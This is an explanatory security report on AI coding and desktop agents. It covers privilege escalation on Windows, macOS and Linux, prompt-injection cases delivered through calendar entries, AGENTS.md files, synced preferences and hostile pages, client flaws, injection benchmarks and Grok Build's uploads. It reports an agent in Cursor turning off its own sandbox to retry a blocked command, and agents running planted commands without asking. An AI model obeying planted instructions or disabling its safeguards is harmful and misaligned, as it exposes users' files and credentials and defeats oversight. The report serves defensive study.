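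**Reviews by a second model.** Claude Code and Codex CLI can have a second model review an action before they carry it out. Li and colleagues made the reviewer fail in five ways, including empty replies and dropped connections, and both clients blocked the action every time. On harmless actions, Codex CLI's reviewer approved 30 of 30 and Claude Code's approved 14 of the 15 that reached it. The researchers did not try to make either reviewer approve a harmful action, although both reviewers read text that the agent had written.

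**Session transcripts.** Claude Code and Codex CLI could rewrite their own session transcripts in bypass mode. When a user resumed a session, all three clients treated a forged transcript entry as a message from the user in 24 of 24 runs. Any ordinary program running in the user's account can forge an entry, because it can write to the user's files. After an incident, an investigator would need logs from outside the account to be sure of what the agent had done.

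## What changes when the user is an administrator?

An agent with ordinary user rights can read the user's documents and rewrite its own transcripts, but it cannot change the operating system or open other people's private files. An agent running under an administrator account can obtain the rights to do both. Many people use an administrator account every day without having chosen to, because it is the first account on a new Windows PC or Mac. Johansson wrote in *The Long-Term Impact of User Account Control*, a column for IT professionals, that over 90 percent of Windows users ran with administrator rights when Windows Vista was new.

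Security companies disagree about whether an administrator's agent also has administrator rights. Netwrix's *AI agents can inherit local admin rights* (2026) says, "If the account has local admin rights, so does the agent." Delinea's *Securing Local AI Agents* says a Windows administrator's agent starts without administrator rights. Both companies sell software that removes these rights from users, so neither has a reason to understate the danger. Microsoft's documentation supports Delinea.

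### How Windows holds back an administrator's rights

Windows attaches an access token to every process. The token records the user's account, groups and privileges, and Windows checks it when the process tries to open a file or change a setting. Under User Account Control (UAC), introduced in Windows Vista, an administrator who signs in gets two tokens (Microsoft, *How User Account Control works*). One carries full administrator rights, and the other, called the filtered token, identifies the same person without those rights.

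*Inside Windows Vista User Account Control*, an article by Microsoft engineer Mark Russinovich, describes how Windows restricts the filtered token. The token keeps only five minor privileges, including shutting down the computer and changing the time zone. It still lists the administrators group, but Windows can use that membership only to deny access, never to grant it.

Windows then starts the desktop with the filtered token, and programs that the user opens from the desktop inherit it. These include the agent's client, which passes the token on to the commands and MCP servers it starts. To a program, an administrator in this state looks like a standard user, according to Microsoft's guidance for developers. So an agent that an administrator opens in the usual way starts without administrator rights.

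Elevation happens when a new process starts. If one of the agent's commands launches a program that requests administrator rights, Windows dims the screen and shows a prompt. By default, an administrator only has to click Yes, while a standard user has to enter an administrator's credentials. Once approved, the program and anything it starts get the full token. The client keeps the filtered token, but if the program is a shell that runs the model's commands, those commands have full control of the machine.

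An agent running under an administrator's account does not start with full administrator rights, but it can get them if the user approves a User Account Control prompt. Windows normally shows this prompt on a separate, secure desktop that only Windows processes can access, so an agent that works through screenshots and clicks cannot press Yes itself. Delinea expects the user to press it, because the user has just asked the agent to do some work and the prompt looks like part of the job.

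Netwrix's description is correct for an agent started from a terminal that the user opened with "Run as administrator", because the client inherits that terminal's full token. It is also correct for a computer with UAC switched off.

### Why the prompt is a weak barrier

Microsoft publishes criteria for deciding which Windows flaws it will fix with a security update. They depend largely on security boundaries, which separate code and data with different levels of trust. Microsoft counts the separation between two user accounts as a boundary. It lists User Account Control (UAC) among features that add some protection but have limits by design, and by default it does not fix ways to bypass them.

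The main limit is that both tokens belong to one account. An administrator's elevated and ordinary programs share files and settings, so an ordinary program can influence what an elevated one does. Russinovich explained this when Vista was new and called elevations "conveniences and not security boundaries". He also pointed out that the prompt identifies the program that will get administrator rights, but not what the program will do with them.

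Windows 7 weakened the barrier further by letting a number of Microsoft's own programs gain administrator rights without a prompt, to spare users some interruptions. In January 2026, James Forshaw, a security researcher at Google Project Zero, reported that a public tool listed 81 techniques for getting past UAC. Microsoft had closed some of them in major Windows updates, but others still worked silently on the latest version of Windows 11, and malware regularly used known ones. Users can set Windows to prompt every time, but few do.

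Delinea's "single consent prompt" is therefore the most protection the default settings provide between an administrator's agent and full control. An attacker who gets the agent to run a command could include a working bypass, so the user would see no prompt. The attacker still has to mislead the model first, and antivirus software may recognise a well-known bypass.

### Administrator Protection

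Microsoft's replacement, Administrator Protection, no longer uses a shared account. *Evolving the Windows User Model* (spoofy, 2025), a post by a member of one of Microsoft's security teams, describes the design. An administrator still signs in with reduced rights, but when the user approves an elevation, Windows runs the program under a hidden local account created for that person. This account has its own files and settings, which an ordinary program cannot change. It has no password, and only certain Windows system processes can sign in to it.

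Windows destroys the administrator token when the program ends, according to Microsoft's *Administrator protection* (2026). The user has to authorise every elevation through Windows Hello with a PIN, fingerprint or face. Microsoft's own programs can no longer elevate silently. spoofy counted 23 such programs and about 92 internal interfaces that worked the same way, and reported that the design fully or partly blocked 78 of 79 known UAC bypasses.

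Microsoft asked Forshaw to look for weaknesses before the release. Forshaw found nine ways to gain full administrator rights without a prompt. Some were old UAC problems with public test cases, and others were mistakes in the new code. One arose from five Windows behaviours that were harmless until Microsoft combined them, and Forshaw found it hard to say which was the bug. Google Project Zero (2026) later traced five of the nine to a single root cause in the feature that lets accessibility software operate the windows of more privileged programs. Microsoft has fixed all nine.

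The feature first reached ordinary versions of Windows 11 in an optional update in October 2025. Microsoft disabled it on 1 December because of a compatibility problem with an application. Forshaw thought this problem was unlikely to be related to the nine flaws. The feature began to return on 27 August 2026, switched off by default. *Administratorschutz in Windows 11 aktivieren*, an article in the German trade magazine IT-Administrator, reports that later monthly updates delivered it to all devices on the supported versions. Microsoft's security baselines, the recommended settings that many companies apply, switch it on. In companies that use them, people without administrator rights may no longer be able to connect to a computer by Remote Desktop.

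Its official status has also changed. In 2025 spoofy described the feature's main aim as "a strong security boundary" between elevated and ordinary programs. Microsoft's release notes, *August 27, 2026—KB5120998 (OS Builds 26200.9278 and 26100.9278) Preview* (2026), describe it as "not classified as a formal security boundary". Forshaw had welcomed the feature largely because Microsoft would treat silent bypasses as security bugs and fix them. Microsoft treated the first nine this way, but its published criteria do not commit it to fixing others.

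Microsoft has also advised against enabling the feature on machines that need Hyper-V, its virtual machine software, or the Windows Subsystem for Linux (WSL), which runs Linux programs on Windows. Many developers rely on WSL, and developers are among the heaviest users of agents that run commands.

Even when Administrator Protection works as designed, the user still decides whether a program gets administrator rights. Forshaw expects malware to keep gaining those rights by getting users to accept the prompt, and would have preferred a system that granted specific extra rights for specific tasks. Forshaw advises users "to never run as an administrator", whichever version of UAC they have.

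### Macs and Linux machines

On a Mac, an administrator's programs run with ordinary rights plus membership of an administrators' group, which allows a few extra things, such as adding programs to the shared Applications folder. The administrator has no second token. For larger changes, macOS asks for an administrator's password or, in some cases, a fingerprint.

In a terminal, administrators usually use sudo to run a command as root, the account with full control of the machine. An agent can put sudo in front of any command, but it does not know the password, so the command won't run unless the user types it. After that, sudo stops asking for a few minutes, normally only in the same terminal, so whether the agent's next sudo command runs without a password prompt depends on how the client starts its commands.

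A password is a better check than a click, but a user can give it away. According to Microsoft's UAC documentation, software that imitates the Windows consent prompt gains nothing when an administrator clicks Yes, but software that imitates the credential prompt can capture the credentials. A misled agent could ask for the password in the chat without imitating a prompt, and a user who typed it there would also send it to the provider.

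Root on a Mac still has limits. While System Integrity Protection is on, even root cannot alter core system files. Privacy controls also still apply, so a command run as root in a terminal without Full Disk Access cannot open the user's mail.

Most Linux desktops also ask for a password before sudo runs a command, but an administrator can waive it for a particular account. Rented Linux servers commonly come with a default account set up this way. A self-hosted assistant such as OpenClaw that runs under that account has root rights, although the account looks like an ordinary one. Ready-made programming environments commonly use the same setting, which does less harm if the environment is a disposable container with none of the developer's credentials inside.

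Docker, which packages programs in containers, offers a less obvious route to the same rights. On Linux its background service normally runs as root and accepts commands from any member of the "docker" group, so membership amounts to full control of the machine. Developers often join the group so that they don't have to type sudo with every Docker command. A coding agent started by a member can use Docker too, and often has good reason to, because many projects build and test their software in containers. A developer who still requires a password for sudo may wrongly think that the agent cannot become root. Docker can also run in a "rootless" mode, in which the service has only an ordinary user's rights.

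### Clients that bring their own administrator rights

Some programs install a separate helper program that runs in the background with administrator or system rights. A client might need one to manage a virtual machine, filter network traffic or install updates for all users of the computer. The user approves the installation once. Windows then starts the helper as a service, and macOS and Linux have equivalents. A service does not run with the user's filtered token, so it can use its rights without another UAC prompt.

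The safety of this arrangement depends on how the helper handles requests. A well-designed helper performs only a short list of operations and checks which program sent each request. If it accepts general commands from any program in the user's account, it gives all of them administrator rights, and using a standard account makes little difference. An attacker who controls the client's update channel could also replace the helper with a version that starts with full rights. Netwrix notes that agents increasingly install a local component the first time they run, and recommends that companies allow elevation for that one installer instead of giving the user administrator rights. This limits the agent's other commands but not the commands the helper runs.

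### The same command on four machines

Suppose one of the forty invoices from the earlier example contains a planted instruction, and the model follows it. The model returns a command that uploads the invoice folder to the attacker's server and turns off the firewall so that the attacker can connect to programs on the computer. Assume that the client runs the command without an approval prompt and that no sandbox restricts it.

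| Where the agent runs | Invoices uploaded? | Firewall turned off? | What the user has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows, standard account | Yes | No, unless someone enters an administrator's credentials | Type a name and password |
| Windows, administrator account with UAC | Yes | Only after a click, unless the command gets past UAC | Click Yes |
| Windows, terminal opened as administrator | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
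| Linux, account with passwordless sudo | Yes | Yes | Nothing |

Under the standard account, the upload needs only the right to read the user's files and use the network. Windows blocks the firewall change and returns an error, which the client sends to the model. The model may try again with a command that requests elevation, and Windows then prompts for an administrator's credentials. An office worker usually doesn't have them, and the IT department can set Windows to deny such requests without a prompt. At home, the same person often owns both accounts and can type the password.

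Under the administrator account, the first attempt fails in the same way because the client has the filtered token. The attempt to elevate brings up a prompt with two buttons. The prompt might accurately name a Windows command-line program and show Microsoft as its verified publisher, but it doesn't mention the firewall. A user who only wanted invoices renamed might wonder why the agent needs administrator rights, but one who had asked it to install a program would expect a prompt at about that moment. With Administrator Protection, the user would have to confirm through Windows Hello, but would have no better idea of what the command does.

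When the client is started from an elevated terminal, the user has already approved administrator access, perhaps earlier that day to install a printer driver. The client inherits the terminal's full administrator token, and each command inherits it from the client. A command to turn off the firewall therefore runs without a prompt, whether an attacker planted it or the AI issued it by mistake.

On the Linux machine, the client has ordinary rights, but the command only needs to begin with sudo to run with administrator rights. This doesn't require an attacker either. Online instructions often recommend sudo when a command fails for lack of permission, so a model may try it unprompted after an error.

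### What full control adds

Under Microsoft's criteria, administrators "are in control of the security of a device" and can, for example, disable security features and uninstall security updates. An agent with administrator rights could therefore remove protections that would otherwise have caught its next action. Microsoft does not treat the line between an administrator and the kernel, the core of Windows, as a security boundary. According to Microsoft's older server documentation, an administrator can also install a service or driver that affects every user of the computer. Software that an agent installs this way can remain after the user deletes the account in which the agent ran.

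An ordinary program can forge an agent's session transcripts. One with administrator rights can also clear the system's logs, which leaves an investigator only the records that the computer had sent elsewhere. The August 2026 Windows update previewed a feature that may help with those records. It lets authorised software attach an agent identifier to a process's token. Windows protects the identifier, passes it on to any processes started from there, and includes it when the agent signs in to services through a Windows component. This could help a company tell the agent's sign-ins from the user's, but it doesn't restrict what the agent can do.

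Other people who use the computer are exposed as well. Administrator rights let a program read and change their files, as Russinovich notes. Netwrix adds that the program can also access the memory where Windows keeps sign-in credentials. On an office computer, these may include the credentials of a support technician who has worked on it and can log in to many others. In May 2026 Microsoft added to its criteria a protection meant to stop even an attacker with administrator rights from copying certain private keys off the machine. The stated goal covers only copying, so an attacker who controls the computer may still be able to use the keys there.

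The upload succeeded in all four cases without any of this, because a standard account does not protect a person's files from that person's own programs. Microsoft's *PsExec, User Account Control and Security Boundaries* made this point in 2007 about a tool that removes administrator rights from a program before starting it, warning that programs started this way "are running as you" and can read and write any file that the account can. For someone who owns a computer alone and keeps invoices, photographs and saved logins on it, a standard account mainly protects software that the owner could reinstall. Delinea acknowledges the same limit in its own product, which by design does not stop an agent that stays within the user's existing permissions.

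## How do outsiders get the agent to act for them?

In the invoice example, the harm began when the model followed a sentence that a stranger had written. In this kind of attack, the client uploads something containing hostile text, the model treats that text as an instruction and returns a tool call, and the client carries out the call with the user's rights.

A defender can interrupt the attack at any of these stages. The client could keep strangers' text away from an agent that can run commands, the model could ignore the planted instruction, or the client could refuse the tool call or ask the user to approve it. Some attackers skip the middle stage by exploiting an ordinary programming flaw in the client, so the model's resistance to manipulation hardly matters.

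### From a calendar entry to a command

Claude Desktop Extensions add functions to Anthropic's desktop app. Each one is an MCP server in a single package, which a user installs with one click, like a browser extension. Unlike browser extensions, which run inside the browser's sandbox, these run directly on the computer, where they can read files, run commands and use stored credentials.

*Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*, a February 2026 report from the browser security company LayerX, describes a test on such a computer. The user had connected Claude to Google Calendar and had an extension that could run commands. The user asked Claude to check the latest events and "take care of it". One event contained an instruction, in plain words, to fetch code from the internet and run it. Claude did so without asking for confirmation.

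Anyone can send a calendar invitation. Claude chooses which connected tools to use and in what order, and nothing in the client stopped text in the calendar from influencing how Claude used the tool that runs commands. The calendar tool or the command tool alone would have been much less dangerous.

LayerX rated the problem 10 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard scale for the severity of software flaws, and estimated that it affected more than 10,000 users of 50 extensions. It called the attack "zero-click", although the victim must install an extension that can run commands and then make a vague request. Claude mistakenly treated a calendar entry that anyone could have written as the user's own wish, though its reading of the request was plausible because people do write tasks for themselves in their calendars. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic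 Declines Fix* reports that Anthropic declined to change the behaviour.

An agent can also cause harm without running anything outside its sandbox. In January 2026, two days after Anthropic released a preview of Claude Cowork, the security company PromptArmor showed that a document with invisible text could make the agent send out a user's files. The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch* reports that the commands ran in Cowork's virtual machine, which could contact only approved internet addresses. Anthropic's upload service was on the approved list, so the agent used it to upload a confidential file to the attacker's account. The filter checked the destination but not who owned the account. The attack also worked on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model.

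### Instructions in places the agent trusts

Calendar entries and documents are recognisable as outside material, so an attacker does better to place text where the agent looks for its owner's instructions, such as in AGENTS.md. Developers use this file to tell an agent how a project works and which commands to use. Codex follows the copy in the folder where it starts.

In October 2026 the security company Forever Security reported that it had stopped a customer's coding agent from installing a known malicious software package. According to the company's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, the agent was following an AGENTS.md file in the customer's Downloads folder, which an attacker had written to look like engineering notes. Nobody at the customer knew how the file had got there.

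A web page can save a file to the Downloads folder without a click, and the page's author chooses the file's name and contents. This rarely mattered in the past, because operating systems ask the user before running a program from the internet. Text files skip that check because they cannot run. But an agent started in that folder reads the text and carries out the instructions in it. The mistake is to assume that a folder on the user's own disk contains only what the user put there.

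Forever Security tested the customer's file with Codex in an isolated virtual machine, and Codex fetched and ran the attacker's package. The researchers also reproduced the attack on Claude Code. The planted text instructs the agent to change its own configuration. The attacker can then run software on the machine or obtain the agent's login token.

This is one live case, and the company blocked it before any code ran. The tests show only that a web page could have delivered the file. Forever Security also reports that about half of its customers run a coding agent inside a Downloads folder and that about a quarter of agent sessions open a real browser. The customers are companies, so the first figure is not the share of individual users who do this. An agent that browses on its own could download the file from a hostile page while nobody is watching, and another agent could read it days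 later.

Testers at the security company Pentera reached a victim's computer through the victim's cloud account. They broke into a service that combines people's email inboxes and used the victim's inbox to sign in to the victim's Claude account. Claude has a Personal Preferences field where users can enter their name, preferred tone and standing instructions, and it syncs to every device on the account. The testers put disguised instructions there, and Claude Desktop loaded them the next time the victim opened it.

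If the victim had an extension that could run commands, Claude ran the testers' command while answering an ordinary question. Otherwise, Claude showed a false error message telling the victim to install one. Most people would probably believe an error message from an assistant they use every day.

The boundary here was between the user's web account and their desktop computer. A change to the preferences on the website took effect on the desktop without a new login or a warning. Training a model to distrust web pages would help little, because the preferences arrive through a channel meant for the user's own wishes.

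Criminals already take over Claude accounts. In September 2026 Anthropic signed out affected users after malware had copied login cookies from their computers, according to Engadget's *Anthropic automatically signs out Claude users to protect them from hackers*. The thieves used up the victims' usage allowances and ran up charges, and Engadget mentions no planted preferences. Planted preferences would add little on a computer that already runs the thief's malware, but they could give the thief a route to the victim's other computers and a way back in after the victim had cleaned the first one.

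Oasis Security found a shorter route into the same app, a web link that could open Claude with a prompt already filled in. On the website, the user still had to press send. The desktop app ran the prompt at once, before the user could read it, and a display quirk let the researchers keep the hostile part off the screen, according to Expert Insights' *Claude Desktop Flaw Let A Single Link Steal Data And Run Code*.

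Oasis Security says the attack worked on a default installation with no extensions. The prompt made Claude retrieve an earlier private conversation and upload it to storage the attacker controlled. For users who had also installed a popular file-access server, the same click could later run code on the machine. The attack left an instruction that took effect when the user next asked the agent to write a file.

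### When the client is at fault

Sometimes an attacker only needs the model to open a page. In June, Microsoft (2026) described such an attack, which it named AutoJack, on its own AutoGen Studio, a tool for building and testing agents. The tool runs a service on the developer's computer that starts MCP servers on request, and three weaknesses combined to expose that service.

The service accepted connections only from the same computer (localhost). That rule keeps out a hostile page in the developer's own browser, but not one in the agent's browser, which ran on the same machine as the service. The program's login check skipped this service because the developers had planned to build a separate check into it and never did. The service also started whatever program a request named, without comparing it to a list of permitted ones.

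A page that the agent opened could start any program under the developer's account. In Microsoft's demonstration, an agent followed a user's request to summarise a web page, and the page opened the calculator on the desktop. Microsoft says its filter for planted instructions might catch text that lures an agent to a hostile page, but does not intercept what the page's code does next.

AutoJack put few people at risk, because the vulnerable code was never in a published package. It exposed only developers who built the tool from source before the maintainers fixed it. But many developer tools have the same weakness of trusting any connection from the same machine. Microsoft recommends that such tools require a login even for local connections, and that the agent's browser run under a different user account, in a container, or in a virtual machine.

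Several coding assistants now include a browser so that the agent can preview a web page it is building. An ordinary browser treats every page as hostile, so it does not let a page run commands, a local file read other files, or anything but the browser itself write the address bar. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* reports that Forever Security tested five assistants against these rules and each broke one.

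| Assistant | What a page or file could do | Status on 29 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Get the agent to run a command, after one keypress by the user | Fixed on 1 October |
| GitHub Copilot | Display a false web address | Fixed on 13 October |
| Claude Desktop | Read files outside its project | Fixed |
| Microsoft VS Code | Read files outside its project | Not fixed |
| OpenAI Codex | Read files outside its project | Not fixed |

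In the last three assistants, the model's judgment played almost no part. The developer asked the assistant to set up a project, then clicked a link it offered to a file in that project. The file's code could then read the rest of the disk, including SSH keys and access tokens, and send out what it found. Claude Desktop and VS Code did limit the code to its project folder, but the limit did not cover everything the code could start. Codex had no such limit.

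The Cursor attack did work through the model. The page showed the developer a harmless-looking button that hid a command for the agent. When Cursor's sandbox blocked the command, the agent turned the sandbox off and tried again, although the page contained no instruction to do so. The attack did not always succeed.

Noma Labs found that a disguised report file could run code in the preview pane of Anthropic's Claude Code Desktop and steal credentials, according to Cybernews' *Claude Code's preview pane could leak your secrets*. Three layers of protection covered the pane, but files above a certain size took a different path that lacked one of them. Anthropic rated the flaw's severity 8.7 out of 10. The researchers found a way around the company's first fix, and Anthropic then released a more complete one.

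Extensions can have flaws of their own. Koi Security found that three Anthropic connectors, for Chrome, iMessage and Apple Notes, passed text into commands without cleaning it first. Anthropic fixed them, according to Cyber Security News' *AI Double Agent Attack Turns Claude Desktop to Execute Remote Code*. Claude Code also reads a settings file from shared projects, which teams use to give every member the same configuration. Anyone who can contribute to the project can edit this file, and Check Point Research found that it could lead to code running on a colleague's machine.

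### How common are flaws of this kind?

The best count of security flaws is for OpenClaw, whose code is public. In the June 2026 audit cited earlier, Zhang and colleagues collected all 602 security advisories that the project published between 31 January and 15 May 2026, almost six a day. They could recover the faulty code for 446 of these. Maintainers and reviewers had rated 12 of the 446 critical, 134 high, 250 medium and 50 low.

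The audit sorts the flaws by the boundary that failed. Untrusted text can get into the prompt or the agent's memory, and data from the model can reach the file system or a command without a check. A tool can act outside its permitted area. The agent can send a request to the wrong address, write a password into a log, or obey a caller who has no right to give it orders. The most common type in the official classification was authorization bypass, in which a caller gets around an existing check, with 77 cases. There were also 31 cases of path traversal, in which a crafted file name leads outside the intended folder, and 30 of command injection.

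These are old types of mistake, but an attacker who exploits them in an agent can act with all the user's rights. The audit also shows why a model that refuses every dangerous request may not protect its user. The client might discard the refusal when it interprets the model's reply, or start an add-on's setup code before it checks permission. In one advisory, an attacker could exploit a web address that the program copied into an error message. In another, the name of a folder became part of the model's standing instructions, where a filter for suspicious documents would probably not look.

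Zhang and colleagues then tested whether automatic tools could find the flaws. They used the 229 advisories from before April to write search rules for two widely used code scanners and kept the 217 later ones for testing.

| Scanner | Later flaws found with standard rules | With the added rules |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 21.7% | 66.8% |
| CodeQL | 13.8% | 75.1% |

The standard rules do badly because they were designed for websites, which don't load add-ons or build prompts. The improved figures are somewhat generous, since a scanner got credit for flagging anything in a file that the later repair changed. On the full OpenClaw code from June 2026, the two scanners produced 3,473 and 3,756 warnings. One reviewer checked 25 from each scanner and judged three of each 25 correct, a precision of 12 percent. At that rate, a maintainer would have to read about eight warnings to find one that matched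 a real pattern of weakness.

The audit covers only the reported flaws in one program, OpenClaw. The count is high partly because many people were examining it, and companies that keep their clients' code private may have fewer flaws or only fewer published ones. The audit does show that better models would not have prevented most of these flaws, because the fault was in the program around the model.

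### How often do current models follow planted instructions?

Developers now publish how often prompt injection succeeds against their models. The most useful comparison comes from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, which Anthropic included in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, the test report published with the model. The benchmark has 1,130 different attacks in 28 scenarios, which involve coding, tool use and screen control, according to The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026).

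A single attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2 percent of the time. Attackers can usually try again, so the benchmark also gives the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts. One figure in the table, for Claude Fable 5, comes from The Decoder. The rest come from the card, as quoted by the security writer Schneier (2026) in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*.

| Model | Attack succeeds within 15 attempts |
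|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (1 September 2026) describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model to date on the external benchmark for planted instructions. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards.

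Anthropic also tested Opus 5 as a browser agent. Without extra protection, 3.7 percent of attacks succeeded. With the safeguards of "auto mode", none succeeded in 129 scenarios. Auto mode combines a scan of whatever Claude reads with the classifier that reviews its actions. If each scenario is an independent trial, the true rate could still be about 2 percent.

These are large improvements within a few months. Opus 4.6, from February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment but did far worse when it controlled a screen. VentureBeat reports that a single attempt in the screen setting succeeded 17.8 percent of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6 percent of cases without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them. An average over coding, tools and screens can therefore hide a weakness in one of them.

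Results from different tests can't be read as a trend. Digital Applied (2026) cites a coding result from Anthropic's June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Adaptive attacks, which change in response to the model's defences, succeeded at a rate of 0.41 percent, against 2.09 percent for Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. No attacks had succeeded against the older Opus 4.6 in an earlier coding test, so the June test was probably harder.

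Even an attack with a low success rate can affect many people. If one planted text reached 10,000 agents and worked 0.2 percent of the time, about 20 of them would follow it. An attacker can also choose the target carefully, whereas a benchmark averages over attacks that may not suit the situation. Researchers at the AI Now Institute designed an attack on Claude Code and Codex for when they search other people's software for vulnerabilities, a job that requires reading code that may be hostile. Planted instructions let the researchers run unauthorised code through Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 4.8, and through Codex running GPT-5.5.

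None of these percentages covers the AutoJack page or the preview panes, where the model did nothing wrong. They are also of little use for judging the risk from planted preferences, which reach the model as the user's own instructions.

### Did the user agree to this?

Vendors fixed the flaws in Cursor, Copilot and Anthropic's connectors, but rejected several other reports because they believed the user had already consented. Anthropic told Pentera that preferences and MCP connectors can execute code by design, that the attack showed "expected functionality rather than a security vulnerability", and that the attacker must first take over the account. Pentera says Anthropic had related improvements on its roadmap. Anthropic and Microsoft declined Forever Security's reports on embedded browsers, citing Workspace Trust, the prompt in which a developer confirms that a project folder is trustworthy.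 OpenAI had not replied by late October to a report from July.

There is a reasonable argument for this position. Programming projects contain scripts that run when a developer builds or tests them, so opening a hostile project was dangerous long before agents existed. Somebody has to decide which code is acceptable, and the vendor cannot know where a folder came from. Similarly, a person who installs an extension that runs commands has asked for that ability. Even Forever Security says that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch in the Downloads case, because an agent that follows AGENTS.md is working as intended.

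Gal Weizman, the Forever Security researcher who wrote up the browser findings, argues that users have no real choice about whether to consent. "Not trusting a project inside an AI harness makes it unusable," Weizman told Help Net Security, so everyone clicks "Trust", and the prompt "provides zero protection to the user".

Weizman bases the claim that everyone clicks without thinking on professional experience, not measurement. But the argument doesn't depend on how many people do so, because even a careful user can judge only what the folder contains at that moment. A colleague's update or a download can add a hostile file the next day, and the user has no reason to answer the question again. The question also covers only one folder, but in VS Code, Codex and Claude Desktop a file in that folder could read the whole disk. A developer might well accept that a project's code will run but not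 expect a report preview to collect SSH keys from elsewhere on the disk.

Anthropic's decisions have been hard to reconcile. It declined Forever Security's report on Claude Desktop, filed on 23 July, but accepted a report that Noma filed the next day. Noma's report appears to concern the preview flaw that Anthropic later rated 8.7. If trust in a folder covered such behaviour, Anthropic would have had no reason to fix the flaw.

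When a vendor classifies a behaviour as intended, it has no flaw to announce and no deadline for a repair, so users mostly learn about the risk from security companies that sell protection against it. According to CSO Online's *Anthropic’s DXT poses “critical RCE vulnerability” by running with full system privileges* (2026), Anthropic did not dispute the facts of the LayerX report. The argument that followed was about whether vendors should ship safe products or corporate security chiefs should adjust the settings, but home users have no security chief to do that for them.

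LayerX proposed that calendar data should never pass to a tool that runs commands unless the user has explicitly agreed to it at least once. The client would then ask when a stranger's text is about to cause an action, and not only when the user opens a folder or installs an extension. That question would be easier to answer well because it would concern one source and one action. However, users would see more prompts, and those who trust every folder without reading may approve these the same way.

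## What do these services send to their providers, and can the user stop it?

The attacks on Claude Cowork and Claude Desktop sent a user's files to a stranger. In ordinary use, the client sends files to the provider, and the user has agreed to at least some of that. In the invoice example, the provider received supplier names and bank details because the model needed them to choose new file names. A user who accepts this may still not know what else the client uploads.

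### Three flows of data

*Task material* is whatever the model works from, such as the user's request, the files the agent opens and the output of its commands. No setting can stop the service from sending this material to the provider while the model runs in the cloud. The user can only reduce the amount sent, for example by starting the agent in a folder that contains only the files needed for the task. The amount is often larger than people expect because the agent decides which files are relevant.

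*Usage statistics and error reports* show the maker how people use the program and where it fails. For the invoice task, they might include the client's version, the number of tool calls and an error code, but no supplier names. Telemetry is data a program sends to its maker beyond what the current task needs, and the word usually refers to these statistics and reports. Zed, which makes a code editor, ties usage data to a random number, which it may link to the user's email address if the user has signed in. Users can open a log of everything the editor has reported.

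*Bulk copies of the workspace* contain the whole folder or project in which the agent works, including files the agent never opens. A client might make one for backup, for a search index or for the provider's own purposes. If the agent were working on the invoices, the copy would include any tax return in the same folder.

A bulk copy of a software project can contain much more than the current files. Most developers use Git, a program that records every saved version of a project. The project and its history together are called a repository. If a developer saved a password in a file and deleted it a week later, the password is still in the history. According to *Only Z.ai can open the code Z.ai uploaded* (Stan, 2026), a repository can also contain abandoned lines of work, the names of internal servers, and notes that nobody expected an outsider to read.

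### How researchers tell the flows apart

The client encrypts its traffic, so an ordinary network log shows only addresses and amounts of data. To read the contents, a researcher can run an intercepting proxy on the same computer, where everything that passes between the client and the server is readable, as it is on a model router. The client normally rejects the proxy because the computer does not trust the proxy's certificate, but the computer's owner can add that certificate to the trusted list. This method fails with programs that accept only their maker's certificate.

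In *What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI*, the pseudonymous researcher cereblab (2026) used such a proxy on version 0.2.93 of Grok Build, a terminal coding agent from Elon Musk's xAI (also called SpaceXAI). Grok Build accepted the proxy's certificate, and the proxy recorded the destination, size and contents of the client's requests, along with the server's replies.

cereblab also put a unique string of characters in each file of a test project. If a file's string turns up in a captured request, the contents of that file have left the computer. To separate task material from bulk copies, cereblab planted a marked file and told the agent to reply "OK" without reading anything. The marker of an unopened file should not appear in the requests to the model, so if it appears in other traffic, the client has copied the file for some other reason.

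Weaker ways of checking for uploads can mislead. cereblab first measured the traffic of the Grok Build process alone, saw less than 1 MB, and wrongly concluded that large uploads were failing. In fact, a separate process did the uploading, and some data went straight to Google's servers. An emptying upload queue on the disk doesn't show that uploads succeeded either, because the client also clears the queue when it gives up.

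### What Grok Build sent

When Grok Build read a file, the client sent its contents to the model unaltered, even for a .env file, where developers commonly keep passwords and API keys. The client also uploaded an archive of the session to storage, and that archive contained the fake password and key from the test project. Any cloud agent sends the model the files it reads, but cereblab objected that Grok Build did not remove the secrets and that xAI kept a second copy. The fake key did not have the format of a real one, so the test does not rule out a filter for recognisable keys.

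The client also uploaded the whole repository. In one session, cereblab used a 12 GB repository of random data, which the agent did not read. The requests to the model totaled about 192 KB, while the uploads to storage included 73 pieces of about 75 MB each, or 5.10 GiB in all.

5,476,083,317 ÷ 196,705 ≈ 27,839

The storage uploads were therefore roughly 27,800 times as large as the traffic to the model. cereblab stopped recording while uploads were still running, so a longer recording would have given a higher ratio. An ordinary project would give a far lower one. In a real project with 47 files and four saved versions, the upload was 152,102 bytes. The model could not have been reading the files in the test, because 192 KB of requests cannot carry 5 GiB of random data. The uploads continued after the account reached its free usage limit and the server refused further requests to the model.

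The smaller test gives the best evidence about individual files. The client packed the repository into a git bundle, a single file that holds a project and its history. cereblab rebuilt the project from the captured request and found the marked file that the agent was told not to open. cereblab repeated the test on an unrelated project and got the same result.

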